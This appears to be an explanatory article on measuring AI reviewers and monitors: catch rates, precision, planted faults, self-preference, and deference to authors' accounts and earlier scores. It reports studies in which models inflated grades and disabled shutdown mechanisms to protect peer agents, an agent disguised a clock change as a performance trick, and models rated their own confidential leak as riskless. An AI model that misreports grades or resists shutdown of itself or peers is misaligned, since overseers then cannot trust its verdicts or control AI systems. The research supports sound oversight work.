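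A refusal is neither an approval nor a rejection, so the overseer should report the refusal rate separately. It should then count refusals in the other rates according to what would happen to the refused work in practice. Leaving refusals out is only safe when comparing how well models judge the cases they don't refuse.

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 faulty submissions and 1,000 sound ones, and refuses to review a fifth of each. It rejects 64 of the remaining 80 faulty submissions and 40 of the 800 sound ones. On the submissions it reviews, its catch rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 5%. If refused work goes ahead unreviewed, the reviewer stops only 64% of the faulty submissions. If refused work waits for a person, 84% of the faulty submissions are held up, but so are 24% of the sound ones.

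Replies that a program can't read raise the same problem. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 9.7% of verdicts were missing, often because a judge had failed to reproduce the item it was judging. When a panel of 14 judges needed eight votes to accept an item, each missing vote counted against the item. The panel's largest error in estimating how often a model's output was valid fell from 14.8 percentage points to 4.8 after the researchers recovered most of the missing verdicts.

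### Judges that rarely reject

Jain and colleagues studied feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote comments explaining the mistakes, and the same 14 then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, and the work for five of those models took an estimated 200 hours.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues called this pattern agreeableness bias. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges.

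Overall accuracy hides this gap because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. With 925 valid comments and 75 invalid ones, a judge exactly at the two limits would correctly accept 888 valid comments and reject about 19 invalid ones, so it would be right 90.7% of the time. A program that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Averaging the accuracy rates for valid and invalid comments is more informative, since the judge then scores 60.5% and the program 50%.

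The judges in that study date from 2024 and 2025. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) covers newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. With a basic prompt, the accuracy of eight judges ranged from 93.7% to 98.1%, but between 64% and 97% of their errors were lenient. This suggests that accurate judges still tend to err towards approval, though it doesn't give their catch rates, since the mix of errors also depends on how many of the answers were wrong to begin with.

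### How many alerts are real

When faults are rare, even a reviewer with a high catch rate and a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose it reads 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% are bad, and it catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It then flags 80 of the 100 bad transcripts and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only 80 of its 575 alerts, or about one in seven, are real. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes about 96 hours and still doesn't find the 20 bad transcripts the reviewer missed.

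The share of alerts that are real is the reviewer's precision:

precision = (catch rate × base rate) / [catch rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

| Bad transcripts (of 10,000) | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 495 | 13.9% |
| 500 (5%) | 400 | 475 | 45.7% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,000 | 250 | 94.1% |

Test sets often contain about as many faulty cases as sound ones, as in the last row. A developer may report 94% precision from such a test for a reviewer whose alerts will be wrong six times out of seven in use. Unlike precision, the catch rate and false alarm rate carry over to a different base rate if the cases are otherwise similar.

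Under the bell-curve assumption, lowering the cut-off to catch 95 of the 100 bad transcripts would raise the false alarm rate to 20%, or 1,980 false alerts. Reducing the false alerts to about 50 would mean catching only 46 bad transcripts. Hall and Thompson faced this trade-off and concluded that the auditors they tested could not feasibly catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour.

They thought the same auditors would be extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, since that doesn't require knowing which alerts are real. The calculation rearranges the formula for the approval rate:

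share of bad work = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, the reviewer flags 5.75% of transcripts, so the estimate is 0.75 / 75, or 1%. Jain and colleagues fitted the same relation to many judges at once. Using human labels for five models' comments, they estimated how often a sixth model's comments were valid, with an error of at most 1.2 percentage points.

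The estimate of how common bad behaviour is depends heavily on the false alarm rate, which the overseer knows only from the test. A rate of 5% measured on MALT's 1,014 confirmed harmless transcripts has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, which becomes about 1.8 points in the final estimate. With that much uncertainty, the overseer couldn't distinguish 1% bad behaviour from none. The method works much better when bad behaviour is common.

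### A perfect score on 60 faults

Suppose a reviewer catches all 60 planted faults. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero, because a reviewer that misses a few per cent of faults will sometimes get through 60 without missing any. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching all n faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is approximately:

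highest plausible miss rate = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a reviewer catches all 60 planted faults, the rule puts the upper bound on its miss rate at 5%. To show that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% of faults, an overseer needs to plant about 300, and the reviewer has to catch them all.

How precisely a test can measure the miss rate for one kind of fault depends on how many faults of that kind it contains. Ghafouri's test had only 12 errors in the most harmful category. Judges who saw the agents' actions but not the record system's responses missed none of them, and the confidence interval for their miss rate ran from 0% to 0%. Ghafouri calculated this interval by repeatedly resampling the results, which can never produce a miss if the original results contain none. For a single judge and 12 faults, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 22%. Those judges also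 flagged around 40% of the correct records, so some of their catches may have been luck.

The rule also assumes that the planted faults are independent and resemble the faults the reviewer will encounter in actual use. The overseer may learn little more from sixty versions of one mistake than from a single version.

### What can spoil the test

Planted faults are often easier to find than real ones. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute used several methods to fabricate examples of agents causing harm, then gave them all to the same monitor. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of the successful attacks, depending on the method, and a safety report could have given either figure alone. An overseer should make faults by several methods and report the worst result along with the average.

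METR acknowledged a similar weakness in MALT, where the prompted misconduct is often obvious. Long transcripts also seem harder to judge than short ones. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined several collections of reward hacking examples and tested six models as detectors. At the same cut-off, the four strongest detectors with full results had catch rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE, the two collections in which agents use tools over many steps, than on the others. The collections differ in other ways too, so length may not be the cause, but a good result on short examples is weak evidence that a model will review coding agents well.

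A reviewer that recognises the test may look harder for faults than usual, and staged material can be easy to spot. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how hard it was to tell transcripts of staged coding tests from transcripts of real use. The staged transcripts scored 4.6% for realism, which rose to 32.8% when the system staging the tests had real codebases, instructions and tool definitions. The study tested agents that do the work, but a reviewer can also recognise an artificial submission.

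To check whether a reviewer could recognize planted faults, the overseer can mix planted and real submissions and ask a separate model to pick out the planted ones. If that model does much better than chance, the reviewer might also be able to tell them apart. For a more realistic test, the overseer can place faults in the reviewer's normal stream of work and block them at a later stage so that they don't reach users. The overseer can also search the reviewer's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a reviewer can suspect a test without mentioning it.

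Wrong labels distort both the measured catch rate and the measured false alarm rate. METR estimates that 6% of MALT's unreviewed transcripts have the wrong label, which is why it tested monitors only on the reviewed ones. Suppose an overseer used the unreviewed transcripts as sound cases, but 6% of them contained misconduct. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 5% would appear to have a false alarm rate of 9.5%, and about half of those alarms would be correct. A perfect reviewer would appear to have a false alarm rate of 6%. A person should therefore read the cases where the reviewer and the label disagree, and some where they agree, since the reviewer and the label can both be wrong.

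Some cases have no clear label. METR labels attempts at misconduct even if they failed, and what an agent was attempting is sometimes debatable. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) object to scoring AI judges in software engineering against a single label that pools the opinions of people who disagreed. They propose grouping cases by how far the people agreed and, within each group, comparing the judge with a person whose opinion is left out of the label. A reviewer that disagrees with the label as often as a competent person does has not necessarily failed.

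### Inability or leniency

If the test is sound, varying the cut-off helps show whether a low catch rate comes from inability or leniency. Suppose reviewers G and H each catch 40% of planted faults, but G wrongly rejects 0.1% of sound work and H wrongly rejects 20%. On the bell-curve assumption, lowering G's cut-off until it wrongly rejects 5% would raise its catch rate to about 88%, while holding H to the same 5% would reduce its catch rate to about 15%. G's problem is mostly leniency, which a new cut-off fixes, whereas H's is inability, which calls for better evidence or a better model.

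If a reviewer gives scores, the overseer can calculate both rates at every cut-off from a single run. Researchers often summarise the result as the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In tests by Quan and colleagues, GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3% of clean responses at a cut-off of 50 out of 100, partly because its scores were generally high. A higher cut-off would reduce these false alarms, but no cut-off would make it as good as the best detectors, because its AUROC was only 0.817, compared with about 0.96 for theirs.

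The agreeable judges in Jain and colleagues' study gave verdicts without scores, but their rejection rates can still be compared using d′. A judge that rejects 25% of invalid comments and 4% of valid ones has a d′ of about 1.08. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of invalid comments and 16.2% of valid ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.07. By this measure, Gemini was stricter but no better at telling invalid comments from valid ones. Both judges were poor at this, so the problem was more than leniency.

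If a reviewer answers only yes or no, the overseer can ask it for a probability instead, or repeat the test, first with instructions to reject at the slightest doubt and then with instructions to reject only when certain. Prompts move the reviewer's cut-off for rejection. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, a longer prompt left GPT-5.5's total errors almost unchanged, at 36 instead of 38, but its lenient errors fell from 31 to 18 while its overly strict ones rose from 7 to 18.

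Sometimes changing the cut-off makes little difference. METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, so most cut-offs would have produced the same verdicts. The agent that slowed the clock scored 0, as did some harmless agents, so no cut-off could have separated them.

That score of 0 might instead be a result of deference. The agent had presented its change as a performance trick, and a monitor that accepted this description would have had no reason for suspicion. A planted-fault test can't distinguish deference from an inability to see the fault, because it changes the work but not what the author says about it.

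## Same work, different author

A planted-fault test changes the work and keeps everything else the same. To test a reviewer for partiality, an overseer instead keeps the work the same, changes who appears to have written it or what will happen to the author, and compares the verdicts. Since the work is identical, any consistent difference must come from what the reviewer believes about the author.

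### Swapping the label

The overseer starts with a set of submissions, some sound and some with known faults, and makes several copies of each that differ only in the named author. One copy names no author, and the others credit the reviewer's own model, another model from the same company, a model from a different company, and a person. The reviewer judges every copy in a fresh conversation and in random order, because a reviewer that saw two copies together could recognise the test.

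The unlabelled copy helps explain a gap in approval rates. If a reviewer approves 70% of faulty work under its own name and 50% under a rival's, it may be favouring itself or penalising the rival. It is favouring itself if it also approves 50% of the unlabelled copies, and penalising the rival if it approves 70% of them.

Suppose the reviewer judges 200 faulty submissions twice, once under its own name and once under another company's. It gives the same verdict both times on 160 of them. It approves 30 only under its own name and 10 only under the other name, so:

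gap = (30 − 10) / 200 = 10 percentage points

A model's verdicts vary from run to run, so some would have changed even with the same labels. But those random changes should be equally likely to go in either direction. If the label made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about once in 450 such tests.

Even if a reviewer really does treat the same work differently depending on its author, it may have a good reason. If 10% of one author's submissions are faulty and 1% of another's, a reviewer that knows this should need less evidence to reject the first author's work. When a missed fault and a false alarm do equal harm, it should reject the first author's work if the evidence is at least 9 times as likely to appear in faulty work as in sound work. For the second author, the evidence should be at least 99 times as likely. An overseer can check whether track records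 explain the difference by also submitting the work under an invented name, which the reviewer can't know anything about. The overseer may also prefer to hide the author from the reviewer and take the track record into account on its own. Otherwise a good reputation can count twice, once in the reviewer's verdict and again when the overseer decides how far to trust the work.

### Favour and leniency

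The label swap distinguishes favour toward a particular author from leniency toward everyone. A reviewer that is lenient toward everyone lets faults through under every name, so its results don't differ between labels. Reviewers J, K and L below each judge the same work under two labels.

| Reviewer | Faulty work rejected, own label | Faulty work rejected, other label | Sound work rejected, own label | Sound work rejected, other label |
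|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 56% | 56% | 1% | 1% |
| K | 56% | 80% | 1% | 5% |
| L | 56% | 80% | 5% | 5% |

J, K and L all have a catch rate of 56% on work under their own names, so testing them only on that work would not show how they differ. J is lenient toward everyone. K can tell faulty work from sound equally well under either label, with a d′ of about 2.5, but it requires stronger evidence to reject work under its own name. L gets worse at telling faulty work from sound when the work carries its own name, with its d′ falling from about 2.5 to 1.8.

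If K and L treat unlabelled work like a stranger's, hiding the author would raise their catch rates to 80%. It would not help J, which needs a different cut-off.

### Do models prefer their own answers?

In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that language models comparing news summaries favoured their own. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the stronger its preference. But summaries have no answer key, so a model might have preferred its own because they were better.

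*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where answers could be checked for correctness. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The judges weren't told which model had written each answer, and they saw every pair in both orders because models often favour whichever answer comes first.

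Most of the preference was deserved. Chen and colleagues looked at the questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly. In mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate judge, preferred its own answer, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions.

These figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong when only one of two models is right. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions, exactly one of the two is right on each, and the judge is right on 95. If it prefers its own answer on all 95 and on 4 of the other 5, then 95 of its 99 self-preferences (96%) are deserved, but it has rejected the better answer on four of the five questions where its own was wrong, which are the cases where an overseer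 most needs a reviewer.

Even the undeserved part may not come from a model favouring itself. A model that gets a problem wrong may find the same wrong answer convincing whoever wrote it, or it may not understand the problem and guess. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a competing answer, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's that was also worse than the competing one, so that the judge had no answer of its own to favour.

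excess self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the self-preference they measured exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows some of the results.

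| Judge | Task | Picked its own worse answer | Excess over control (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | 46.8% | −22.2 |

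The effect disappeared on news summaries, the task that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 was less likely to pick its own weak summary than another model's. However, some larger models still clearly preferred their own answers. Several of these results come from small samples. Qwen2.5-72B's mathematics figure is based on only 20 questions, and GPT-4's on 59. Roytburg and colleagues also used GPT-5 to grade the summaries, so "worse" means only that GPT-5 rated them lower.

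The two studies disagree about whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and the Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more. All of these judges are several generations old, so the control is more useful to an overseer today than the percentages.

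A reviewer may favour its own work because it recognises the style, even without a label. Swapping the names can't detect this, because the style stays the same. To test for favour based on either name or style, an overseer can give the reviewer its own work and equally faulty work from another model, each under both names.

### Rating one's own action

Many coding agents check their own work before submitting it. Often the developer adds a question at the end of the conversation, asking whether what the agent just did was correct or safe. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking this way changes the answer.

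In the baseline condition, Khullar and colleagues started a new conversation and put the action to be rated in the user's message. In a second condition, the action appeared in one of the model's own earlier messages, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the action and rated it in the same reply. The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

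To study ratings of code correctness, Khullar and colleagues had models write patches for real software problems and rate them, then used the projects' own tests to determine which patches worked. They measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one. The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline condition, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply.

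When AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.89, the share of pairs of working and failing patches rated in the wrong order rose from about 1% to 11%. If the ratings for working and failing patches follow bell curves of equal width, a reviewer that wrongly rejects 5% of working patches would catch about 95% of failing ones at an AUROC of 0.99, but only about 54% at 0.89.

The AUROC can also stay the same when a reviewer favours its own work, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. Suppose a reviewer rates three failing patches 2, 3 and 5 and three working ones 6, 8 and 9, and approves anything rated 6 or more. Its AUROC is 1. If it adds one point to every rating because the work is its own, the AUROC is still 1, but the failing patch previously rated 5 is now approved. If the ratings of the failing patches instead rise to 4, 7 and 7 while those of the working ones stay the same, two of the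 nine pairs are in the wrong order and the AUROC drops to 0.78. An overseer should therefore report approval rates at the cut-off in use as well as the AUROC.

The code ratings resembled the second case, in which reviewer L is less able to judge work under its own name. Khullar and colleagues found that the models raised their ratings of failing patches more than their ratings of working ones.

The effect extended to safety. In one test, comments planted in code had led the model to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline condition, but 0 when it had leaked the document itself. Reversals toward a higher risk rating were five to ten times rarer. Giving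 a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

The format of the question alone might have caused the bias, regardless of who produced the action. To check, Khullar and colleagues put other models' patches into the reviewer's earlier turns. The gap mostly disappeared in the coding tests, so the bias there depended on the model having written the patch as well as on the format. But in prewritten scenarios about scam emails and suspicious pop-ups, models still rated actions as less risky when they appeared in the models' own turns, even though the models had not generated them.

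A planted-fault test with a fixed set of examples can therefore overestimate how well a model will review its own work. In the coding test, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 on patches that the reviewer had not written, even when they were presented as its own. A developer who set a cut-off from that result would let through more faults than expected once the reviewer judged its own output.

Changing the stated author had little effect on ratings. When the patch stayed in the user's turn and the prompt attributed it to the reviewer, another model or nobody in particular, a model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of 10. An overseer who only changed the name in the prompt could therefore conclude that a reviewer is impartial, then deploy it in a conversation where it isn't. The test has to convey authorship the way the real system does. If the real reviewer continues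 the author's conversation, the test must compare that setup with a fresh conversation containing the same work.

Khullar and colleagues used short, simple conversations, so the bias could be stronger or weaker after an agent has worked for hours. They also stressed that the bias appears in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. A reviewer's leniency toward its own work is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that it is colluding with itself.

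### When a low grade means shutdown

An overseer can also keep the author the same and change what will happen to it. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, tasks that would lead to another AI agent's shutdown. They never told the models to protect the other agent, but reported that all eight sometimes did, a behaviour they called peer-preservation.

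Two of the scenarios involve grading. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes them in full. In one, the model works for a fictional company called OpenBrain and writes a financial report on the other agent. Twelve months of accounts show losses, so the company's guidelines require a C, the lowest grade, which triggers shutdown. In the other, the model marks 20 of the agent's answers to mathematics, science and factual questions. Company policy is to shut down any agent that averages below 80%, and the researchers chose answers that deserve less. Other versions replace the questions with word associations or fictional harmful content.

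Before grading, the model reads a memory file about 47 rounds of trust games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, with the agent. The file gives the agent a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 (a good peer), 5.2 (a neutral one) or 2.1 (a bad one). The games are unrelated to the work the model grades.

A model might give an undeserved pass because it marks generously or can't tell that an answer is wrong. The researchers therefore ran the same grading task without any mention of shutdown, and subtracted the result:

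inflation due to shutdown = share of inflated grades when failure means shutdown − share of inflated grades when no shutdown policy exists

If a model inflates 45% of grades with the shutdown policy and 30% without it, the policy accounts for 15 percentage points. The other 30 points come from leniency or inability, which would also inflate grades for an author with nothing at stake. Comparing the grades given to good peers and bad ones then shows how much the model's relationship with the author matters.

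Potter and colleagues found that models inflated grades to keep other agents above the threshold, and that peer-preservation was stronger toward good peers but also occurred with bad ones. The models sometimes revealed this purpose in their written reasoning. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and reasoned that this would lift the other agent above the threshold. The study's most striking percentages come from scenarios other than grading. The 99.7% that Kahn reports for Gemini 3 Flash is how often it disabled the shutdown mechanism for a good peer when it had access to the settings.

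Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical, and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. An overseer can see a refusal and respond to it, so a refusal is less dangerous than a false grade. But refusals need a separate count here too, because the inflation formula divides by all runs, including refusals. A model that refuses 40 runs out of 100 and inflates 15 of the remaining 60 grades has an inflation rate of 15%, even though it inflated 25% of the grades it gave.

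Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, ran a separate experiment in which four models faced shutdown decisions about themselves or a peer. Some models protected the peer there too, but not all did. Some overrode the instruction, some refused on principle, and some complied fully.

### A replication, and a human colleague

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication from the Second Look Fellowship research programme, used five of the original models to repeat the scenarios that had produced significant results. Most trends went in the same direction, with more protection for better peers. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team then reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged setup and could not reproduce their published figures either. Google may have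 changed the model without changing its name, so an overseer should run all the conditions of a test at the same time rather than compare new results with an older baseline.

The replication used 50 runs per condition, enough to confirm the direction of an effect but not its size. In the example with inflation rates of 45% and 30%, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way with 50 runs per condition.

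The replicators also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the history of trust games the same. Across the four models they tested, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. This counts against the idea that models are loyal to other AI systems in particular. It fits better with a general reluctance to harm someone the model has a history with, although the replicators did not investigate the cause. A reviewer with this reluctance is unreliable whenever it knows that a rejection will hurt someone, whether the author is a person or a machine.

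Two of their checks apply to any label swap. The first is whether the reviewer read the label, since it can't respond to one it hasn't read. The smallest model they tested, Qwen3.5-2B, opened the memory file in only about 46% of runs, but a one-sentence reminder raised that to 99%. For the second check, another model read the graders' reports and identified the subject as a person or an AI. It gave the intended answer in more than 95% of cases, so the graders had evidently understood which they were grading.

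### Objections to the shutdown experiments

Critics have argued that the models may have recognised the scenario as a simulation and played along. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) notes that Anthropic has found that its own models can tell when they are being tested. OpenBrain is an invented company, and a model could easily guess the expected ending of a story about an AI that must condemn its trusted partner. Potter's team has acknowledged that role-play could explain the behaviour, as could imitation of patterns in the training data or an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training.

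Their follow-up includes versions designed to be less artificial. Some replace OpenBrain with the model's real developer, so GPT-5.2 receives its instructions from OpenAI. Others run inside commercial agent software, with real file systems in place of simulated tools. Agents still found signs of staging there. In 16 runs they discovered that the file supposedly containing the other agent was almost entirely zeros, though the researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result. Those runs tested whether agents would copy a file to save a peer, so they are only indirect evidence about grading.

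The wording of the prompts raises another doubt. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research which found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation work, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. But her team did tell the model to read its memory, which contained only its relationship with the agent it was about to grade. A model could reasonably take that as a hint that the relationship was relevant.

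The bad-peer condition answers part of this objection because it contains the same hint but produces less protection. The follow-up also replaces the trust games with a record of casual conversations about topics like weather and astronomy, and varies the peer's name, so a Gemini model may judge a Gemini, Claude or Llama agent, or one from an invented family called Alpha. Another version instructs the model to assign grades strictly from the financial data and not to inflate them. A reviewer that still inflated grades after that instruction would be very unlikely to have misunderstood the task.

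Others object to the name "peer-preservation". Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute said that the models were "just doing weird things" and that researchers should try to understand them better. Yujin Potter answered that the term describes an outcome, not a motive, according to Axios. The grading test doesn't depend on a claim about motive, because it measures only whether the grade changes when the consequence changes.

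An overseer can make the test much less artificial by running it on its own reviewer with its own submissions. It adds one of two sentences, chosen at random, to the usual instructions, telling the reviewer either that a rejection only returns the work for revision or that repeated rejections will lead to the author being withdrawn from service. The reviewer gets no memory file and no story about a partner. A difference between the two versions in its verdicts on identical faulty work would show that the consequence matters in the setting where the overseer relies on the reviewer. If there is no difference, the overseer has ruled out only an effect of this consequence, stated in this way. In that case, Khullar and colleagues' results with written labels are a reason to repeat the test with the information placed where the reviewer would normally find it.

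## Same work, different account

Along with their name, most authors give a reviewer an account of the work, such as a summary of the changes or a statement that the tests pass. An overseer can find out how much the reviewer's verdict depends on that account by rewriting it and keeping the work the same. This directly tests deference in Goldman's sense.

### The two-by-two design

The overseer starts with matched pairs of sound and faulty work, as in a planted-fault test, and writes two accounts for each pair, one that sounds confident and one that sounds doubtful. Each account has to fit both the sound and the faulty work, so neither can mention the fault. The accounts should also describe the same steps, because if the confident one adds a test result, the reviewer has a new fact and may be right to change its verdict.

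Each pair produces four combinations, and the reviewer judges each one in a fresh conversation because earlier turns can affect its judgment. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, 2026) cites a study by Temkit in which, across 12 models, the positive or negative tone of earlier turns shifted judgments of an unchanged item, most of all when the model was uncertain about it.

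Suppose the reviewer judges 100 cases of each combination and approves the following numbers.

| | Confident account | Doubtful account | Difference made by the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound work | 98 | 70 | 28 |
| Faulty work | 75 | 30 | 45 |
| Difference made by the work | 23 | 40 | |

The two effects are the averages of these differences:

effect of the work = (23 + 40) / 2 = 31.5 percentage points

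effect of the account = (28 + 45) / 2 = 36.5 percentage points

In these cases, the account therefore affects the verdict more than the work does, by 5 points. That difference is the approval rate for faulty work with a confident account (75%) minus the rate for sound work with a doubtful account (70%), because the other two cells cancel when one effect is subtracted from the other. With 100 cases per cell, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. The overseer can be sure that both the work and the account matter, but would need about 600 cases per cell to be fairly sure which matters more.

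The reviewer catches 70% of faults when the author sounds doubtful but only 25% when the author sounds confident, a gap the averages also don't show. This is the most worrying result because nobody else is likely to look for faults in a confident author's work.

This reviewer can still tell faulty work from sound work. Its d′ is about 1.05 with doubtful accounts and 1.38 with confident ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The confident account mainly raises the cut-off.

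Adding a third column with no account helps. If the reviewer approves 95 sound and 70 faulty submissions without an account, confidence has little effect and the reviewer is mostly penalising doubt. That is a separate problem, because an author trained against such a reviewer would learn to stop admitting doubt.

### Judges that can check for themselves

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers that can run code and query databases rely on what they find. Four models judged whether other agents had completed their tasks. The judges could read each agent's full record and inspect the files or database it had worked on.

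Each judge assessed each task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a short note which falsely reported that an expert had already reached the opposite conclusion, and repeated the process. An automatic check supplied the right answer. The researchers counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong:

harmful flip rate = correct verdicts that the note turned wrong / all verdicts that were correct without the note

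The rate reached 40% in the worst combination of judge and data set, and every judge was affected on all five data sets. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but still failed the agent because, according to the note, an expert had found the work incomplete.

Brown and colleagues varied the features of a note one at a time to find out which ones matter, using a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Notes that asserted a fault swayed the judge much more than notes that asked it to check for one. More confident wording had a larger effect. The effect was largest when the note was attributed to a domain expert and smallest when it was attributed to another AI judge. A note that named an authority but asserted nothing had no more effect than filler text of the same length. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted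 to having barely looked led the judge to reverse about one in ten correct verdicts.

The note had its full effect when it appeared in the judge's instructions or in a final message from the user, but about half that effect when the researchers inserted it among the agent's own messages. An author's account usually reaches a reviewer in the agent's own messages, so the headline figures probably overstate how far an author could sway these judges with a similar note.

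On four of the five data sets, false reports of failure did more damage than false reports of success. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, where it was easier to persuade the judges to approve faulty work than to reject correct work. This result is more relevant to AI code review than the other four because the data set consists of real software problems. The researchers suspected tests the agent had written and passed itself made a false report of success more believable. They also thought the judges might have seen this well-known benchmark in training.

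The judges did not usually fail from lack of effort. A panel of three models compared each flipped verdict with the same judge's record without the note. For the two Claude judges, it classed 67% and 75% of the harmful flips as over-trust, meaning the judge investigated as before, reached the correct conclusion, and then reversed it to match the note. The two open-weight judges more often stopped their search early or invented evidence.

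The Claude judges were also somewhat more likely to flip when they had investigated longer. This counts against simply telling a deferential reviewer to look harder. It doesn't show that investigation makes a judge more gullible, since hard cases may take longer and also lead to verdicts that are easier to overturn.

### Seeing an earlier score

A reviewer may also defer to an earlier reviewer. In many systems, an author revises and resubmits rejected work, and the next reviewer can see the previous score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from those below the pass mark.

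Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in that condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's pass rate fell by 14 percentage points. In a further test of GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing task, an earlier score of 1.0 had nearly the same effect as one of 3.9, so the model may have been responding to the earlier rejection itself rather than to the exact score. Scores for code review changed least, by an average of 0.05 points, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of text.

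Kapetanovic and colleagues then used 441 business messages that people had labelled as complying or not complying with a policy. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it judged them without seeing the older model's label, and 11.3% when it saw the label. For the other 219, which the older model had classified correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label, and it adopted that label in 10% of the cases it would otherwise have got right.

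A second reviewer that sees the first one's verdict may miss about half of the errors it would otherwise have caught.

### Nine adjudicators and a rejected paper

Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (December 2026) reported that nine AI adjudicators unanimously recommended accepting a research paper that a conference had rejected. The adjudicators had read reviews written by other AI systems. When they read the original human reviews instead, a majority agreed with the conference.

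The case comes from *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026), by Yuxiang Wei, Jonas Mueller and colleagues. They had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The models went through the stages of a real conference: independent review, author rebuttal, discussion among reviewers, and a final decision. At each stage, the researchers compared the models' judgments with the recorded human ones.

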